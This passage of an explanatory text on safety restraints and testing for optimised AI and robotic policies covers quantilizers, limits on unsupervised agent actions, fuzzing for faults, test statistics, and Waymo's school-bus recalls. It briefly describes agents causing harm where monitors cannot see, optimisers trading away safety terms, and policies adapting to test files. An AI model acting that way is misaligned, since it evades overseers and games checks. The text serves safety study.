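Their method doesn't need a written safety constraint, but it does need data that contain information about harm, and they leave how to produce such data to future work. For the guide dogs, someone would at least have to record how animals react. The agent might also learn to reach states where harm occurs but isn't recorded, for example by passing dogs only where no camera can see them.

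A newer experiment gives some idea of how strong pessimism has to be. Yu and colleagues, whose penalty for unusual answers improved best-of-n selection, also varied the penalty's weight. On school mathematics problems, choosing among 512 answers gave 71.2 per cent accuracy with no penalty, 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. When they based the penalty on a random network instead of the reward model's internal features, accuracy at the same weight of 0.8 was only 74.9 per cent. A mild or badly chosen penalty may therefore do little. The experiment counted correct answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety.

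### Limiting the length of unsupervised action

The operator may also limit how long a system can act before a person checks its work. Osogami proposes this as a basis for regulating AI agents. In its simplest form, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. It must then stop, or continue only under human supervision.

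Developers choose which actions the agent can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, and the agent can record every action it takes. But developers can't observe everything in the world that might make a sequence of harmless actions dangerous. Osogami therefore wants evidence about action sequences that holds whatever ordinary situation the agent starts from. He also argues that existing rules based on training compute miss agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning while in use.

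Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They might count only actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, and ignore internal reasoning. The definition of an action needs careful wording, because "run this program" could count as one action and still change a thousand files. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to all their linked actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without coordination.

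The obvious objection is that one more action can make the outcome much worse. Suppose an agent damages a database in five steps and deletes the only backup in the sixth. Tests that stop after five steps always end with a database that someone can restore. Testers also have to rely on samples, because there are too many sequences to test them all. If 3,000 sampled runs are all harmless, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about one in 1,000. An agent with a longer limit may also plan differently from the first step onwards, so its behaviour under the shorter limit is an imperfect guide.

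Osogami accepts that the length of an action sequence doesn't measure risk directly. He argues that a longer limit gives an agent more dangerous sequences to choose from, and presents the rule as a baseline that others should improve. The rule would slow the spread of autonomous agents, which he intends. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show where the limit should be for any particular agent.

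Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, among other options. A separate program that counts actions and cuts off access would be safer, because an optimiser may sacrifice one term in its objective to gain more reward overall. The person who checks the work must also be able to recognise trouble. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out.

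### Matching the restraint to the task

An operator can combine these methods. For example, the delivery robot could choose from the fastest 10 per cent of trips that staff have made and stop for an inspection after every 20 deliveries. The bound on hidden cost would limit how much worse the robot could do than the staff on average, and the inspections would give someone a chance to notice the dogs.

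| Approach | Suitable tasks | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | People already do the task safely, and a moderate improvement is enough | A base distribution with little hidden harm | Proof of the bound; Carey's tests on three games |
| Aspiration-based agent | A fixed amount is enough, and doing less is acceptable | An accurate model and useful general safety criteria | Proof that it meets the target; no safety test in Dima and colleagues' paper |
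| Impact penalty | Standing still is harmless, and the main concern is lasting change to objects | Observable states and a suitable baseline | Mainly simple settings such as grid worlds, according to Osogami |
| Pessimistic planning | Mistakes are very costly, and someone can take over when the system is unsure | A set of theories that includes the true one | Proofs for idealised agents; a related 2026 test by Yu and colleagues that measured accuracy |
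| Limit on unsupervised actions | Work with natural pauses for review, such as programming | Reviewers who can recognise a problem in time to reverse it | Argument only in Osogami's paper |

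## Testing an optimised policy and watching it in use

Each of these restraints depends on something that may be wrong, such as the base distribution or the reviewers' judgement. The operator therefore has to look for failures in the finished policy before relying on it, and keep looking once the robot is on the street.

Watching a few hundred ordinary trips is a poor way to start testing, because a well-trained policy rarely fails and most of the trips will be uneventful. When a trip does end badly, the last action before the accident is often not the one that caused it.

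Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, set out a procedure that deals with both difficulties:

1. Search for runs of the policy that end in failure, which is called fuzzing.
2. For the states along such a run, decide whether any policy could still have avoided failure for certain.
3. Find the decision after which no policy could.

This procedure picks out a particular bad decision, whereas detectors for aberrant policies react to any unusual behaviour. The procedure needs a written failure condition and a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action, but it does not need their probabilities.

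### Safe states and faults

A state is safe if at least one policy starting from it avoids failure, whatever the uncertain outcomes are. A fault is a decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe state.

Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a busy road. At each step it can raise its speed by 1 metre per step, lower it by the same amount, or keep it unchanged, and it then moves at the new speed. If it brakes at every step from a speed of v, it travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before stopping. A state is therefore safe if at least that much pavement is left.

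| Step | Metres left | Speed | Metres needed to stop | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | Safe | Speed up |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Safe | Speed up |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Unsafe | Brake |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Unsafe | Brake |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Unsafe | Brake |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | – | In the road | – |

The robot enters the road while braking as hard as it can, so an investigator who looked only at the last three decisions would find nothing to correct. The mistake was speeding up at step 2. If the robot had kept the same speed, it would have had 6 metres left and needed only 3.

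A failing run that starts in a safe state must contain at least one fault, because at some point it passes from safe to unsafe. A run that starts in an unsafe state may contain no fault, as in Jain and colleagues' example of an object that crashes into a car whatever the car does.

This definition is so strict that no state is safe if the model allows other drivers to ram the robot at any time, and so no decision counts as a fault. Before testing near traffic, engineers have to limit what the other drivers in the model can do, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front.

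### Searching for failures

To find failing runs quickly, the fuzzer estimates how far each state is from failure and steers uncertain outcomes towards failure. The policy still chooses every action. For the robot, the distance might be the number of metres to the road. One version selects an outcome at distance h with a probability proportional to e^(−h). If a patch of wet leaves could put the robot either 1 or 4 metres from the road, this version picks the 1-metre outcome about 95 per cent of the time.

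Jain and colleagues tested neural network policies for tasks such as solving sliding-tile puzzles and driving a truck along a line without passing its end. They ran each version of their fuzzer 1,000 times per problem. Where outcomes were uncertain, steered fuzzing found many more failing runs than random sampling, except in block-stacking, where no version found any. The block-stacking policies may have been safe, or the fuzzer may have missed their failures.

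A fuzzer is designed to make unlucky events common, so the share of fuzzing runs that fail is not an accident rate. If the robot ends up in the road in 300 of 1,000 runs, engineers have 300 cases to study, but they don't know how often it will enter a road in normal use.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

In principle, a program can settle the safety of every state by a form of value iteration. It gives failure states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly applies

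V(s) ← min over a of max over s′ of V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the possible outcomes of action a. The maximum assumes the worst outcome and the minimum picks the best action. When the values stop changing, the unsafe states are those with the value 1. Most problems have far too many states for this, so Jain and colleagues wrote a search called TarjanSafe that explores only as much as it needs. It tries an action, checks each possible outcome, and tries another action if one of them proves unsafe. If the chosen actions only lead round a loop without failures, the loop counts as safe because the system could stay in it for ever. For the robot, standing still is such a loop.

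TarjanSafe usually returned an answer in a fraction of a second, and it found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failing runs. In the rest, either no state along the run was safe or the program ran out of time or memory. Almost every run with a fault had only one, which makes the results easier to use for repairs. Engineers should still repeat the search after each repair, because retraining may shift the policy to the nearest unblocked strategy.

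The speed of TarjanSafe depends on the problem. Schmalz and Jain (2026) compare it with two alternatives in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, and construct a problem in which TarjanSafe has to follow every path separately. With 30 layers, this problem has only 62 states but more than a billion paths.

| Algorithm | How it works | Work in the best case, if a safe policy exists | Work in the worst case |
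|---|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | Searches forwards for a safe policy | Size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential |
| Prop-U | Spreads backwards from the failure states | Number of failure states | Number of transitions |
| iPI | Repairs a candidate policy | Size of the smallest safe policy | Number of transitions × number of states |

Prop-U has the best worst case but ran out of memory on the benchmarks, which have too many failure states to list. The new algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and looks for a path to failure under that policy. It marks states as unsafe when all their actions can lead to failure, and changes the policy to avoid them. Each unsuccessful round marks at least one more state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

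iPI is a better default than TarjanSafe. The two performed about equally well on Schmalz and Jain's enlarged versions of the 2025 benchmarks, where iPI solved almost all the problems within a second, including some with up to 80 variables. On a new problem based on the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird has to fly through the same obstacles for ever, iPI was exponentially faster at proving states safe. The two were about equal at proving states unsafe, because that rarely requires following every path.

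Neither algorithm can find a missing criterion. If the failure condition mentions only roads, the fuzzer steers the robot towards roads and never reports a distressed guide dog. Engineers should add a condition for every kind of harm they know about, because a written condition lets them test far more situations than they could watch.

### What a clean record shows

Fuzzing can show that a policy fails, but estimating how often it fails requires ordinary trials. If the robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so n trips without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 trips, this is the limit of 1 in 1,000 mentioned earlier.

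A test with failures can still support the same claim, but it needs more trips, about 4,700 with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The operator has to choose the length in advance. If an engineer instead responds to each failure with an ineffective patch and restarts the count, a robot that fails once in 1,000 trips will still eventually complete 3,000 clean trips in a row, after about 19,000 trips on average.

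The trips must also be independent. If the robot repeats 30 situations 100 times each and behaves the same way each time a situation recurs, the 3,000 trips provide only 30 independent results, and the failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

Even a perfect test covers only situations like those in it. Suppose 1 per cent of real trips pass a school as children leave, and the robot fails on one in ten of these, causing one failure per 1,000 trips overall. Tests held during the school holidays would never reveal these failures, however many trips they included. If the tests included trips past schools at leaving time in the right proportion, 3,000 trips would contain about 30 of them, which is too few to show that the robot is safe there. Engineers have to test the dangerous situations separately, with enough trials of each.

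Tests also give weaker evidence when engineers use them to choose a policy, because an unsafe candidate may pass by luck. With 20 candidates, each needs about 6,000 clean trips instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

More trials don't help if engineers test the policy on a fixed file of recorded situations and consult the results after every round of training. They keep the changes that help the policy pass, so the file in effect becomes part of the proxy objective. The policy may then pass all 3,000 situations because it has adapted to their details. The operator should keep some situations away from everyone who trains or selects policies, and use them once, to test the final version.

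### Known and unknown scenarios

In the car industry, the standard ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, gives developers a framework for this work. It covers harm from a system that is working as designed, while ISO 26262 covers faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 addresses causes such as an insufficient specification, which is close to a missing criterion in the sense used here. It sorts scenarios into four groups, illustrated here with the robot.

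| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty pavement in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera at a crossing |
| Unknown | A street parade that nobody planned for but the robot would handle well | A guide dog that the robot's sensor distresses |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they analyse what triggers the harm, change the design or restrict where the system operates, and test the result. For unknown hazards, they set a target for the remaining risk and collect evidence that the system meets it, for example by driving long distances in varied conditions. They must also monitor the system in use, because new hazards may appear after release.

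The standard leaves developers to choose and justify the target, so compliance doesn't guarantee any particular accident rate. No one can count the scenarios in the unknown group, either. Developers can only estimate how often such scenarios cause harm, using the same statistics as for clean trips. The Cruise collision shows how serious the consequences can be when one is discovered on the road.

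### Waymo and school buses

A hazard can also persist after everyone knows about it. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In October 2025 the regulator NHTSA began an investigation after media reports that one of Waymo's driverless cars had passed a bus in Atlanta as children got off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

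Other cases soon emerged. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May, the latest on 11 November. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents documented in Austin. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that a student was still crossing the road in one of them.

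Waymo filed a recall in December. Its account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software that predicts other road users' behaviour in a new way |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the behaviour |
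| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The company says that, after the August release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The fix was meant to give waiting priority over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. This explanation may not cover every incident, since the Atlanta count starts in May, before the release.

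Waymo told KSAT that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. But Austin's school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation there by 1 December, after the fix. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and said the company refused.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children and then drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, the car had sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker wrongly replied "No". The human check was available in time and still failed, so developers need to test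 the remote workers' answers as well as the software.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

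Even if most violations happened after the fix, that doesn't prove the fix had no effect, because the period after it may be longer. For example, if there were two violations a week for the eight weeks before the fix and one a week for the 25 weeks after it, 25 of the 41 violations would come after the fix, even though the rate had halved. Still, a fix that left so many violations would hardly be adequate.

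Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A citation is issued only if someone records an incident and pursues it. The September event that Waymo identified as the first of its kind led to no citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. But the 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, and with the same enforcement, the chance of three school weeks without a citation would be under 1 per cent. If Waymo's claim is accurate, its cars probably behave better than they did in autumn 2025. The November fix may still have been inadequate, with better ones following later.

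Nobody has established the cause of the later incidents, so they are not evidence that optimisation made the cars unsafe. They do show that monitoring should measure violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars drive about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, but few of those miles involve such an encounter. To support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and someone would have to check the recordings.

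### When an update undoes earlier safety

According to Waymo, the feature for priority vehicles existed before the August release and caused this problem only when the predictions changed. An update can therefore make an existing rule dangerous without changing the rule itself.

Neural networks are especially prone to such side effects because the same weights affect behaviour in many situations. When engineers retrain a policy for a new task, it may lose what it learned from an old one, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, propose a way to rule this out for safety. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three steps:

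1. List every state of the old task in which some action could lead straight to harm, and mark the safe actions there.
2. Find a range for each of the network's weights, so that the policy chooses a safe action in all these states wherever the weights lie within their ranges.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any weight that has left its range back to the edge. If a weight may vary from 0.37 to 0.43 and training sets it to 0.46, it goes back to 0.43.

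The second step tests whether the combined probability of a state's k safe actions exceeds k/(k + 1). If it does, the most likely action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75 per cent. To check a range of weights at once, SafeAdapt computes a lower bound on the combined probability across that range.

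Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy produced during retraining chooses a safe action in every listed state. This holds if there are finitely many states and actions, each listed state has a safe action, the original policy passes the test by a large enough margin, and the system always takes the policy's most likely action. The theorem covers safety only on the old task, so the policy may be unsafe on the new one. The permitted ranges may also contain no policy that does either task well.

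The SafeAdapt paper tests its method on two small grid worlds, changing the positions of the hazards between the old task and the new one. In Frozen Lake the agent has to avoid holes, and in Poisoned Apple it has to avoid bad apples. The baselines include elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which only penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Average over ten training runs | No restriction | EWC | SafeAdapt |
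|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, old task: listed states handled safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, old task: safe trips | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, new task: reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: listed states handled safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: safe trips | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, new task: reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

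In Frozen Lake, mistakes in 12 per cent of the listed states made 90 per cent of trips unsafe, presumably because they lay on the agent's route. In Poisoned Apple, the mistakes lay off the route and every trip was safe. A tester who only watched trips would have approved those policies, though they could fail from a different starting point. SafeAdapt did not reduce reward on the new tasks in the table, but it reduced reward modestly on the new task in a larger 8 × 8 lake.

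The requirement that each listed state has a safe action is harder to meet for anything with momentum. If the robot in the earlier example has a speed of 2 and no pavement left, it enters the road whatever it does. Engineers would have to mark the earlier decision to speed up as unsafe, and algorithms such as iPI can identify such decisions. A car on a real street has too many states to list, so SafeAdapt in its current form can't certify the car.

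For larger systems, engineers have to rerun the old safety tests after every update, including tests of features they didn't change. They can then release the update to a few robots first and decide in advance what would make them withdraw it. Suppose the robots in one district normally average two complaints a month. By chance alone, they would get seven or more in only about one month in 220, so the operator could decide to restore the previous version if complaints reach seven in a month.
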